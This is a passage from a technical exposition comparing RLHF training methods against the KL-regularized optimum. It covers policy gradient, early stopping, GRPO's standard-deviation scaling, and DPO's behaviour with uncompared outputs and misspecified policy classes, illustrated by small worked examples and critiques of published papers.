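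That setting has one correct response per prompt and no KL penalty. When several outputs earn rewards, the weights can affect the final policy. Suppose we always sample from π_ref, leave out the weights and use no KL penalty. REINFORCE then maximizes

Σ_y π_ref(y) r(y) log π(y)

and the maximum is proportional to π_ref(y)r(y). With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the filtered model. Wang and colleagues point out that policy gradient with such rewards is the same as supervised training on the policy's own correct outputs. If those outputs always come from the reference policy, the training target stays fixed. If they come from the current policy, each random change in its proportions carries over into the next batch.

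### Stopping early

Developers often stop training before the policy has moved far from the reference policy, and stopping early can replace a KL penalty. With the exact natural gradient and one logit per output, it gives exactly the policy that is optimal under a penalty. If training starts at π_ref and uses no penalty, then after time t (the step size times the number of steps) the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)). This is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/t, so in the five-output task, stopping at t = 2 gives π* for β = 0.5.

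The ordinary gradient does not have this property. If we stop it when validity reaches 88%, the total probability of the valid outputs is right but the division among them is wrong:

| Output | π_ref | π* at β = 0.5 | Ordinary gradient, no penalty, stopped at 88% validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.10 | 0.176 | 0.105 |
| y2 | 0.22 | 0.388 | 0.485 |
| y3 | 0.18 | 0.317 | 0.291 |
| y4 and y5 (each) | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

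Stopping limits this distortion, but the stopped policy still produces y2 4.6 times as often as y1, compared with 2.2 times at π*.

### Rewarded outputs that sampling never finds

π* can give most of its probability to an output that the reference policy almost never produces. Consider three outputs at β = 0.03:

| Output | Reward | π_ref | π* | Best policy that never produces C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
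| A | 0 | 0.499999 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.500000 | 0.028 | nearly 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.972 | 0 |

A run of 1,000 updates with 64 samples each draws 64,000 outputs. C starts with a probability of one in a million and becomes rarer as B's probability grows, so there is at least a 94% chance that training never samples C. If it never does, the run moves towards a policy that always produces B. That policy has an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.986 for π*, and its total variation distance from π* is 0.97.

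The penalized reward should be the same for every output. This test seems to pass on the policy's own samples, because nearly all of them are B, with a penalized reward of about 0.479. Checking all three outputs reveals the problem, because the penalized reward of C is at least 1.

Sampling C more often may not solve the problem. If we draw half the outputs uniformly, C appears in about one draw in six. But the weight that corrects for this sampling is C's probability under the policy divided by its probability of being drawn, or about six in a million. The expected gradient is therefore as small as before, and even the exact gradient would need millions of steps of size 0.1. The exact natural gradient, which has no factor of π(C), makes C more probable than B after about 520 steps. We can therefore run both exact methods to check whether a missing output is only a sampling problem.

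Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a related limit for sequence models in which only the last layer learns. If the original model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of reward checks their method needs grows in proportion to 1/α. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same information does much better. For a model that guesses uniformly, with a response of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50, 1/α is about 10³⁴. If the reward program instead checks the response after every token, the number of checks grows with the length times the vocabulary size, which is 1,000 in this example.

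In this experiment, when the correct response to a prompt started with almost no probability, training with a reward for the whole response left that probability near zero, but training with a reward for each token raised it. Because the training has no KL penalty, these results concern whether training finds the rewarded output, not how much probability π* would give it.

### GRPO's different target

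GRPO samples a group of G outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes clipped updates as PPO does, usually adding K3 to the loss as the KL penalty. The division changes the final policy because it rescales the reward but not the penalty.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a policy of validity p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. Dividing the reward by it therefore at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. At a validity of 0.1%, the division multiplies the reward by about 32.

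Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with the exact KL penalty, and Vojnovic and Yun analyze it with K3 in the loss. (They call KL(π_ref || π) the reverse KL.) Both ignore clipping. The simplest case has two outputs, one correct and one wrong. At π*, the log-odds of the correct output are those of the reference policy plus 1/β. Mroueh's result for GRPO, without the small constant that programs add to the variance, is

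log(p/(1 − p)) = log(A1/(1 − A1)) + 1/(β√(p(1 − p)))

where A1 is the validity of the reference policy. Since p appears on both sides, the equation can have several solutions or none below p = 1. With K3 in the loss, Vojnovic and Yun obtain

p = [1 + 2β²A1 + √(1 + 4β²A1(1 − A1))] / [2(1 + β²)]

The table compares the final validities at β = 0.5 for two reference policies.

| Method | A1 = 50% | A1 = 0.1% |
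|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum π* | 88.1% | 0.7% |
| GRPO with groups of two, K3 in the loss | 80.9% | 50.1% |
| GRPO with large groups, exact KL | nearly 100% | 17% or nearly 100% |
| GRPO with large groups, K3 in the loss | 94.7% | 80.0% |

The division does no harm in groups of two when rewards are 0 and 1. A group contributes only when one output is correct and the other is wrong, and its standard deviation is then always 0.5. The 80.9% comes entirely from K3 and matches the 81% we found for K3 with undivided rewards. With the exact KL penalty, groups of two would reach π*. But if rewards take more values, the division preserves only which of the two outputs scored higher, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1.

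The entry with two values shows that the number of updates per batch can also change the final policy. Mroueh's analysis solves each batch's objective completely before drawing the next. When validity starts at 0.1%, the standard deviation is so small that the first solution raises validity to nearly 100%, where it stays. If we instead take small exact-gradient steps and recompute the standard deviation after each one, validity stops rising at 17%. Both policies are solutions for the same reward, β and reference policy.

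The result can still depend on the starting policy when β is larger. With A1 = 50% and β = 2, π* has a validity of 62.2%. If each batch is solved completely, GRPO with the exact KL penalty reaches 76.5% when it starts from the reference policy, but nearly 100% when it starts from a validity above about 98.6%. Mroueh proves that every solution has a higher validity than the reference policy, and notes that there may be more than one.

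In every row of the table, the valid outputs keep their reference proportions because outputs with equal rewards have equal advantages. If a GRPO run loses some of its valid outputs, we should look for the cause in the gradient steps and the sampling noise, since dividing by the standard deviation does not cause this loss in the idealized solutions.

With graded rewards, large groups and the exact KL penalty, a plot of log-ratio against reward is still a straight line, but its slope is 1/(βσ) instead of 1/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards for that prompt. The slope can therefore differ between prompts. A check of a GRPO program should first compare the trained policy with these GRPO solutions. If the policy matches one of them, the program is working as designed, and the policy's remaining distance from π* comes from GRPO itself.

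Vojnovic and Yun suggest making π* the target again by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and by correcting the KL term. Many PPO implementations also divide advantages by their standard deviation, but π* remains the target if the reward already includes the KL penalty, because the division then rescales the reward and the penalty together.

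## DPO when the comparisons leave outputs out

DPO learns preferences only from the pairs in its dataset. On a small task, we can omit an output from every pair, train the policy, and measure how that output's probability changes.

### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers output a to output b as

P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Let h(y) be the policy's log-ratio. At the tilted optimum, the reward is βh(y) plus β log Z, which cancels in the difference:

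P(a ≻ b) = σ(β[h(a) − h(b)])

Rafailov and colleagues use the right-hand side as the policy's prediction of the preference and train the policy to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. If w is the preferred output in a pair and l the rejected one, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β[h(w) − h(l)])

Suppose people compare a with b many times and choose a in a fraction p of cases. This pair's contribution to the loss is smallest when the prediction equals p, which means

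h(a) − h(b) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

If p is the Bradley-Terry probability, the right-hand side equals (r(a) − r(b))/β, which is the difference in log-ratio at π*.

### When the minimizer is π*

For DPO to reach π*, the preferences have to follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same reward that defines π*. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor π*, but the scale of the reward matters. If people respond to reward differences half as strongly as under this model, DPO reaches the optimum for 2β instead of β.

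If the output with the higher reward is always preferred, its preference probability p is 1, log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite, and the loss has no minimum. Training then keeps pushing the probability of the rejected output towards zero, whatever the value of β. To compare DPO with π*, we should therefore draw each preference at random with its Bradley-Terry probability.

The comparisons also have to link all the outputs, directly or through a chain. If people compare A with B and B with C, the loss fixes two differences in log-ratio. Those differences and the requirement that probabilities sum to one determine all three probabilities.

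The smaller β is, the more comparisons each link needs. With 100 comparisons between two equally good outputs, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 0.2. Dividing by β gives the standard error of the log-ratio, which is about 0.4 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 0.05. An error of that size changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 1.5 at the larger β and 55 at the smaller. In a very small dataset, the better output may win every comparison by chance, which again leaves the loss without a minimum. With a reward difference of 1 and five comparisons, this happens 21% of the time.

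Finally, the policy class has to contain π*, which we assume in this section.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states similar conditions for its own constrained version of DPO. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, independent samples, a policy class that comes close to the target, and a trained policy close to the best one in that class. Both kinds of closeness are measured only on pairs in the dataset, so these conditions do not determine the probability of an output that appears in no comparison.

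They also claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if π* gives the preferred output in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. A task with two outputs is a counterexample. Let A have reward 1 and a reference probability of 0.02, and let B have reward 0 and a reference probability of 0.98. At β = 0.5, π* produces A only 13% of the time, although people prefer A to B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is smallest when training raises the log-odds of A by log(0.73/0.27)/0.5 ≈ 2, which also gives A a probability of 13%. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum here, even though π* favors the output that people like less.

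Yang and colleagues correctly point out that a policy can reduce its DPO loss while still producing the less preferred output more often than the preferred one. But they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum does the same in these cases. Avoiding this requires a smaller β or a different reference policy, whatever the training method.

### One output that nobody compares

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. People compare A with B as often as we like, but never compare either with C. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss is minimized whenever A is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as B, whatever the probability of C. The table shows π* for four possible rewards of C.

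| Reward of C | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.874 | 0.118 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0.831 | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.083 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 0.207 | 0.028 | 0.765 |

All four policies have the same DPO loss, and no other policy has a lower one. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, but here adding a constant to the reward of C alone changes π* without changing any observed preference.

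Which minimizer we get depends on how we train. With one logit per output, log π(A) − log π(B) equals the logit of A minus the logit of B. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of A, lowers that of B by the same amount, and leaves that of C unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, it ends at probabilities of 0.758 for A, 0.103 for B and 0.139 for C. This is π* when C has a reward of 0.5, halfway between the rewards of A and B.

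C lost probability in this run, but it can also gain probability. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same training ends at 0.373, 0.353 and 0.274. B loses more probability than A gains, and C gains the difference. If the true reward of C is 0, π* would give C only 0.122. In this example, C gains whenever the reference policy produces B more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as A.

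Plain gradient descent still keeps the sum of the compared outputs' logits constant when there are more than two of them. If these outputs all start with the same probability, moving their logits apart can only increase the sum of their exponentiated logits. The probability of an output outside the comparisons can therefore never rise above its starting value.

Learning a separate reward model first does not solve the problem. If the reward model has one number per output, all starting at zero, training it on the same comparisons by gradient descent gives rewards of 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0 for C. The tilted optimum for these rewards is again 0.758, 0.103 and 0.139, so exact RLHF and DPO reach the same policy. If PPO and DPO treat C differently in an experiment, the cause must be something this example leaves out, such as weights shared between outputs or training that stops before the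 optimum.

### Two experiments with missing responses

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can obtain by exactly optimizing a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot obtain every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Their counterexample has three actions with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, in which the first action beats the second. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for the first two actions. This is smallest when b = 0, so one minimizer chooses the first action 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot obtain that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite.

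This difference arises only when π_ref gives some output zero probability. If π_ref gives every output some probability, any full-support minimizer of the DPO loss defines a reward βh(y). This reward fits the comparisons as well as any other, and the minimizer is the tilted optimum for it. The two sets of policies are then the same if the reward model can represent any reward.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks with DPO and PPO on their table of 8 prompts and 8 responses, where the comparisons leave out some responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO applies to every response the policy samples.

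The KL penalty limits the effect of reward errors only when they are small compared with β. If all other responses have equal rewards, an error of 0.09 at β = 0.1 is enough to raise a response's probability under the tilted optimum from 0.11 to 0.23. The experiment therefore does not show that PPO is safe from such errors at a small β.

The rise to 0.23 probably also depended on the network. If the reference policy was close to uniform, each response started near a probability of 0.125, and with a separate logit for each response, an uncompared response could have gained almost nothing. Repeating the run with separate logits would show how much of the rise came from shared weights.

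Yan and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues consider only where the optimization ends, not how training gets there. They tracked the probabilities over 500 epochs on their table of 4 prompts and 10 responses. The eight responses used as preferred or rejected ones started at a probability of 0.12 each, and the two unseen responses started at 0.02 each. At first, the preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Later, the preferred responses also became less probable, while the unseen ones became more probable.

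Their explanation starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities in a pair. The derivative for the rejected response is π(w)/π(l) times as large as the one for the preferred response. If β is below 1, then as π(l) approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit and the one for the preferred response shrinks to zero. They conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting good responses and only suppresses bad ones.

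But training changes a network's weights, and through them the logits, so these derivatives can mislead. With one logit per response, a pair raises the preferred logit and lowers the rejected one at the same rate:

βσ(−β[h(w) − h(l)])

This rate shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two responses grows, and the logit of an unseen response does not change. The preferred response must therefore become more probable relative to the unseen ones at every step. Yan and colleagues saw the opposite late in training, so that decline must have come from the weights that the responses and prompts share in their three-layer network.

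Yan and colleagues also tried a lower starting probability of 0.02, their stand-in for data from another source. The preferred responses did best when both they and the rejected ones started at 0.12. Their probability then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to unseen responses. But because the starting probabilities must sum to one, lowering either group to 0.02 leaves 0.22 for each unseen response, and lowering both leaves 0.42. Each unseen response therefore started at least ten times as likely as a lowered one, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from the source of the data.

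Both tables also use a rule under which the best response always wins, so the DPO loss has no minimum. Yan and colleagues say their task exaggerates the effect, partly because it reuses the same pairs many times, whereas language models usually train on preference data for about one epoch.

### Whether the loss is responsible

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, dispute Xu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that the reward model in that experiment overrated uncompared responses too, so PPO's advantage came from the later stage, when the KL penalty kept the policy near the reference. They suggest that the problem is specific to an extreme design in which only the diagonal response is good and all others are equally bad.

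Ma and colleagues also prove that if π_ref gives an uncompared response zero probability, DPO training leaves it at zero. This is compatible with the three-action counterexample, because Xu and colleagues describe all the policies that minimize the loss, while Ma and colleagues describe where training goes from π_ref. Each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its current value, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. A tiny positive probability gives a similar result in the three-action example. If the first two actions start at almost 0.5 each and the third at one in a million, gradient descent with independent logits only makes the third rarer.

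A second theorem compares DPO with "balanced" losses, whose derivatives with respect to the two compared responses' probabilities cancel. If a response's chance of winning is unrelated to how probable the policy makes it, DPO overestimates uncompared responses less than a balanced loss does. However, the proof computes DPO's predicted preference from the current probabilities without π_ref, which is correct only if the reference policy gives the compared responses equal probabilities. The balanced losses also differ from PPO's policy objective, so the theorem does not directly compare DPO with PPO.

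Both theorems assume that updating one response's logit barely affects the others, so they are a poor guide to the earlier experiments, where the increases seem to depend on shared weights.

Ma and colleagues ran their own test with 20 prompts and 20 responses. The best response to prompt x is response x, and the reward of response y is −0.6(y − x)², up to a constant. They drew preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, so the best response beats a neighboring response 65% of the time. They then removed a random share of the prompt-response combinations from the training data and measured the average reward.

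| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | 3.98 | 4.71 |
| DPO with rebalanced gradients (symmetric version) | 5.40 | 5.30 | 6.15 |

The reward did not fall steadily as they removed more data, and they report no obvious rise in the probabilities of the missing responses. They take this as a sign that the problem may be limited to the more extreme design.

The test by Ma and colleagues is more realistic in having graded rewards and random preferences, but it is weak evidence about missing responses. Both methods did best with 40% of the combinations removed, which suggests that differences between runs may be larger than the effect of removing them, and the paper reports no spread across runs. A large error on a few responses can also have little effect on the average reward. Ma and colleagues made the reference policy with 300 steps of DPO, so it probably already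 favored good responses over bad ones. In the example with A, B and C, an uncompared output loses probability when the reference policy already favors the better response.

The rewards, β = 1 and the reference policy determine π* for all 400 combinations, so a better measure was to compare the probability of each missing response with its probability under π*. We could do this once with independent logits and once with the network. Any error that appears only with the network would come from the shared weights.

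Ma and colleagues are right that the KL penalty matters, but their contrast between the loss and the regularization is partly a matter of wording. DPO has no separate penalty, and its loss constrains only differences within compared pairs, so the lack of constraint on other outputs is a property of the loss. PPO does constrain those outputs, but it pushes the policy towards the optimum for a learned reward that may be wrong.

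### Pairs that rarely include the bad outputs

A dataset can link all the outputs and still contain very few comparisons for some of them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a three-armed bandit. The preference data come from a policy π_data, which may differ from π_ref.

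| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Variance of reward | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| π_data | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| π_ref when π_data is known | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| π_ref when π_data is unknown | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.9995 |

They compare DPO with two methods designed to be conservative about outputs that the comparisons cover poorly. χ²PO (Huang et al., 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty for distance from π_ref. PEPO, their own method, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favors outputs on which the policies agree.

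| Method | π_data known | π_data unknown |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Worse than the other two | Fails |
| χ²PO | Better than DPO | Fails |
| PEPO | Better than DPO | Finds arm 2, given enough data |

Barla and colleagues measure coverage by summing π(y)²/π_data(y) over the outputs. The sum is 1/0.93 ≈ 1.1 for a policy that always chooses arm 2 and 1/0.03 ≈ 33 for one that always chooses arm 3. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest sum for any policy, while PEPO's depend only on the sum for the policy we want to match. χ²PO has a similar guarantee but requires knowledge of π_data.

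DPO has difficulty here because few pairs are informative. If both outputs in a pair come from π_data, 87% of pairs compare an arm with itself. In 1,000 pairs, about 74 compare arm 2 with arm 1 and 56 compare it with arm 3. The rewards are also noisy. If each comparison draws new rewards, arm 2 wins only about 59% of the time, so in roughly one dataset in ten, one of the worse arms will win most of its comparisons with arm 2. In those datasets, DPO would choose the wrong arm almost every time, because the experiment uses β = 0.001 when π_data is unknown, and such a small β turns even a small apparent advantage into a near-certain choice. With unlimited data, DPO would choose arm 2.

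Barla and colleagues explain the failure of χ²PO differently. The method treats an arm that is rare under π_ref as uncertain, even if the dataset contains many comparisons of it. Arm 2 is rare under π_ref in the second setting, so χ²PO discounts its high estimated reward.

χ²PO replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). At χ²PO's own optimum with β = 0.001, this quantity must be 500 higher for arm 2 than for arm 3. Even if we know the mean rewards exactly, solving for the probabilities gives arm 2 only about 12%, while π* almost always chooses it. So χ²PO would miss π* in this setting with any amount of data.

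PEPO estimates uncertainty from the comparisons. It divides the dataset into L parts and trains a policy on each, using a DPO loss that learns slightly smaller reward differences. It then weights each output by the lowest probability any policy assigns it, after correcting for differences in the policies' overall reward level. The final policy is these weights divided by their sum. An arm that wins by luck in one part of the data usually does worse in another, so the minimum keeps its probability low. Arm 2 appears in nearly all the informative pairs, so the policies tend to give it similar probabilities.

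The main theorem requires far more policies than PEPO seemed to need in experiments. For one prompt, n outputs and a failure probability of δ, the theorem sets the number of policies, L, at 7 log(n²/δ)/2, rounded up. This gives L = 32 for 20 outputs and δ = 0.05. In a separate test with 20 outputs, PEPO found the best output in all five runs for every L that Barla and colleagues tried, and it learned fastest with L = 3. The theorem therefore does not explain why so few policies were enough.

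Every arm of the bandit appears in the data at least occasionally, so the bandit also doesn't test the harder case, where an output is never compared. In our example with A, B and C, no comparison includes C. If all of PEPO's policies start from π_ref with one logit per output, training never changes their logits for C. With plenty of data on A and B, they all assign 0.139 to C, the same value as DPO, so taking the minimum does not reflect the uncertainty about C. PEPO's guarantee does not rule this out, because its coverage term divides by π_data(C), which is zero. The term is therefore infinite for any policy that ever produces C, including π*.

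## DPO when the policy cannot express the optimum

The previous section assumed that the policy class contains π*. Without that assumption, reward-based training (any method that maximizes J) and DPO can end at different policies even when every output is compared, the data are unlimited and the optimization is perfect.

### Two ways of getting close to π*

By the identity from the first section, the best that reward-based training can do is the policy in its class with the smallest reverse KL to π*. DPO aims at something else. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited Bradley-Terry preferences it minimizes

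Σ n(a,b) KL( p(a,b) || σ(β[h(a) − h(b)]) )

Here n(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, p(a,b) is the true probability that a wins, h is the log-ratio, and each KL divergence is between two Bernoulli distributions.

To see how the two aims differ, define the error in a pair as

e(a,b) = [r(a) − r(b)] − β[h(a) − h(b)]

At π* every error is zero. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that the gradient of J equals the gradient of

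−(1/4β) Σ π(a)π(b) e(a,b)²

if we hold the weights π(a)π(b) fixed while differentiating. Reward-based training therefore also fits differences between pairs, but it weights each pair by how often the current policy would draw those two outputs. DPO weights each pair by its count in the dataset, and it compares preference probabilities, which hardly change once a reward difference is large. If the class contains π*, both methods can bring every error to zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the weights determine which errors remain.

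### An example with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and policies of the form

π_θ ∝ (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

The reference policy is θ = 0. Only a negative θ makes the best response, a2, more probable, but it also makes the second-best response, a1, less probable than the worst one, a3, so no θ puts all three in the correct order.

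At β = 1, π* is proportional to (e, e², 1). Setting the derivative of J to zero gives a best θ of about −0.995. The policy at this θ gives a2 almost exactly the same probability as π* does, but nearly swaps the probabilities of a1 and a3. The representation gap, the difference between its J and that of π*, is 0.155.

The table also lists the θ values that Gopalan and colleagues report for DPO and three variants. The skewed dataset has 5 comparisons of a1 with a2, 5 of a2 with a3, and 50 of a1 with a3. The equal dataset has 10 of each. Gopalan and colleagues do not state β for these runs, but minimizing the DPO loss at β = 1 reproduces both DPO values, so we computed J at β = 1.

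| Policy | θ | Probabilities of a1, a2, a3 | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| π* | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Best in the class | −0.995 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO, skewed counts | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| IPO, skewed counts | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
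| IPO, equal counts | −0.10 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| DPOP, skewed counts | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AuxDPO, either dataset | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

With skewed counts, DPO makes the best response the least probable, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.895. Maximizing J with the true reward can't lower the average reward in any policy class that contains the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so a policy with a higher J must also have a higher average reward.

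### Why the counts reverse the result

Each pair on its own would give a different θ. The model's log-odds for a1 against a3 are βθ and the true value is 1, so at β = 1 this pair alone would give θ = 1. The pair a1 and a2 would give −0.5, and the pair a2 and a3 would give −2. DPO fits a single θ to all three pairs, so the result is a compromise between these values.

At θ = 0, each comparison of a1 with a3 pushes θ up with a force of 0.231, while each comparison of a1 with a2 pushes it down with 0.462 and each comparison of a2 with a3 with 0.381. Since the loss has a single minimum, θ ends up positive exactly when

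n(a1,a3) > 2 n(a1,a2) + 1.65 n(a2,a3)

With 5 comparisons of each of the other pairs, the threshold is about 18, and the skewed dataset is well above it. Collecting a million times as much data in the same proportions would not change this. Changing β would not change it either, because θ enters the loss only through βθ.

IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that fits β[h(a) − h(b)] to p(a,b) − ½. At θ = 0 its error for each pair is the same as DPO's, so it moves in the wrong direction at exactly the same counts. It moves only about a quarter as far as DPO, in either direction. DPOP (DPO-Positive) adds a penalty when a preferred response becomes less probable than under the reference policy. This discourages lowering the probability of a2, which usually wins its comparisons, but with these counts the penalty is too weak to reverse the direction.

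### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that gives the loss another way to account for the preferences that the policy cannot fit.

1. Give each response y in the data an adjustable offset δ(y), and replace βh(y) in the DPO loss with βh(y) + δ(y).
2. Require that Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0, where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. An offset that satisfies this is a reward that would not move the policy, to first order, if we trained on it starting from π_ref.
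3. Minimize the loss over the policy's parameters and the offsets together, then discard the offsets.

Without the second step, the offsets could fit every preference and the policy would not have to change. In the example, the constraint reduces to δ(a1) = δ(a2). The difference between a1 and a2 then depends on θ alone, which gives 2βθ = −1, or θ = −0.5/β. An offset of 1.5 on both a1 and a2 fits the comparisons with a3, so every pair fits exactly and the counts no longer affect the solution.

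AuxDPO's correction relies on a linear approximation around π_ref, which is accurate when β is large. At β = 1, the best θ is about −1, twice as far from the reference policy as AuxDPO's θ. As β approaches zero, the best θ approaches −2/β, four times as far as AuxDPO's. AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction in this example, but it does not replace computing the best θ.

The evidence for AuxDPO on language models is harder to interpret. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as we would expect if a restricted policy class were the problem.

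But 8 billion trainable parameters far outnumber the responses in the dataset. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint, and the policy can already fit any rewards on those responses, at least near π_ref. The large-model version penalizes violations of the constraint instead of enforcing it, and includes a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The gains may be real, but they may not come from the mechanism in the three-response example.

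### When the reward model is restricted too

Reward-based training usually has to learn its reward from the same comparisons that DPO uses, and the reward model can also represent only a limited class of functions. Shi and colleagues analyze this setting assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, and measure each policy by J under the true reward.

| Reward model can fit the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Result |
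|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach π* |
| Yes | No | Reward-based training finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; reward-based training may not |
| No | No | The same policy if both classes allow the same reward differences; otherwise either can win |

Their main example uses the same one-parameter family with rewards 1, 1 and 0. If all pairs are equally common, DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β, because any θ that favors one good response over the other makes the fit worse. At β = 0.1, the uniform policy has J = 0.667. The best policy in the class has J = 0.890, but it produces one good response almost always and the other almost never. π* divides its probability between the two good responses and has J = 0.959.

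Reward-based training does better here only when β is below 1/3. Above that, the uniform policy is also the best in the class. Even at β = 0.1, exact gradient ascent would stay at the reference policy, because the two directions are equally good and the gradient there is zero. Sampling noise would be enough to move it away.

DPO clearly outperforms reward-based training if we restrict the reward model instead of the policy. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each response, but the reward model must give a3 the average of its scores for a1 and a2. The best fit to the preferences is then a constant reward, so reward-based training returns the uniform policy, with a J of 0.667. DPO reaches π*, with a J of 0.959. This could matter in practice, because developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a system with 6 billion parameters in the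 reward model and 175 billion in the policy.

They argue that the policy is nevertheless more likely to be the restricted one when both models have the same size. A reward model only has to score finished replies, while a policy trained with DPO has to represent the value V(s) of every prefix, which depends on both the reward and everything the reference policy might write next.

When the policy class and the reward class are both too small, the examples in which one method wins are more artificial. In one, the policy class contains every policy except π*, so DPO can get as close to π* as we like. In another, the reward model can assign rewards of 2, 2 and 0 but not the true 1, 1 and 0, and the policy must strongly favor a1 over a2. Reward-based training then overshoots and DPO wins, but the difference in J at β = 0.1 is only about 0.000005. Reward-based training wins an odd example too,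 with a J of 0.729 against 0.667 for DPO, because its reward model can express only one arbitrary reward, which happens to favor a good response. These examples rule out a general ranking of the methods, but they don't show which is likely to do better on a real task.

Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training, can do better than both ordinary DPO and reward-based training with an equally restricted reward model. Shi and colleagues show this numerically with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and θ limited to between −2 and 2. The other two methods stop at θ ≈ 0.76 with a J of 15.6, while online DPO continues to θ = 2 and a J of 20.3. It goes further because the policy produces fewer pairs of a2 and a3, which push θ down, as a1 becomes more common.

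The same change helps in the example with rewards 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, online DPO settles at θ ≈ −0.87, where J is 1.152 and the best possible value is 1.154. The counts in the original dataset have no effect. But the change does not fix every case. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues find that online DPO stays at the uniform policy, even with a sampling rule designed to make its gradient resemble that of J.

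They also tested the main cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model as the true reward. Reward-based training did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and kept the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but weakened the reward model. The results agree with the theory, but with only three random seeds and no known π*, we cannot tell how much of each difference came from optimization.

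### Preferences that no reward can fit

A larger network can make the optimum expressible, but it cannot help if no reward could have produced the preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems with a simple test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for any three responses a, b and c, the log-odds that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a must sum to zero.

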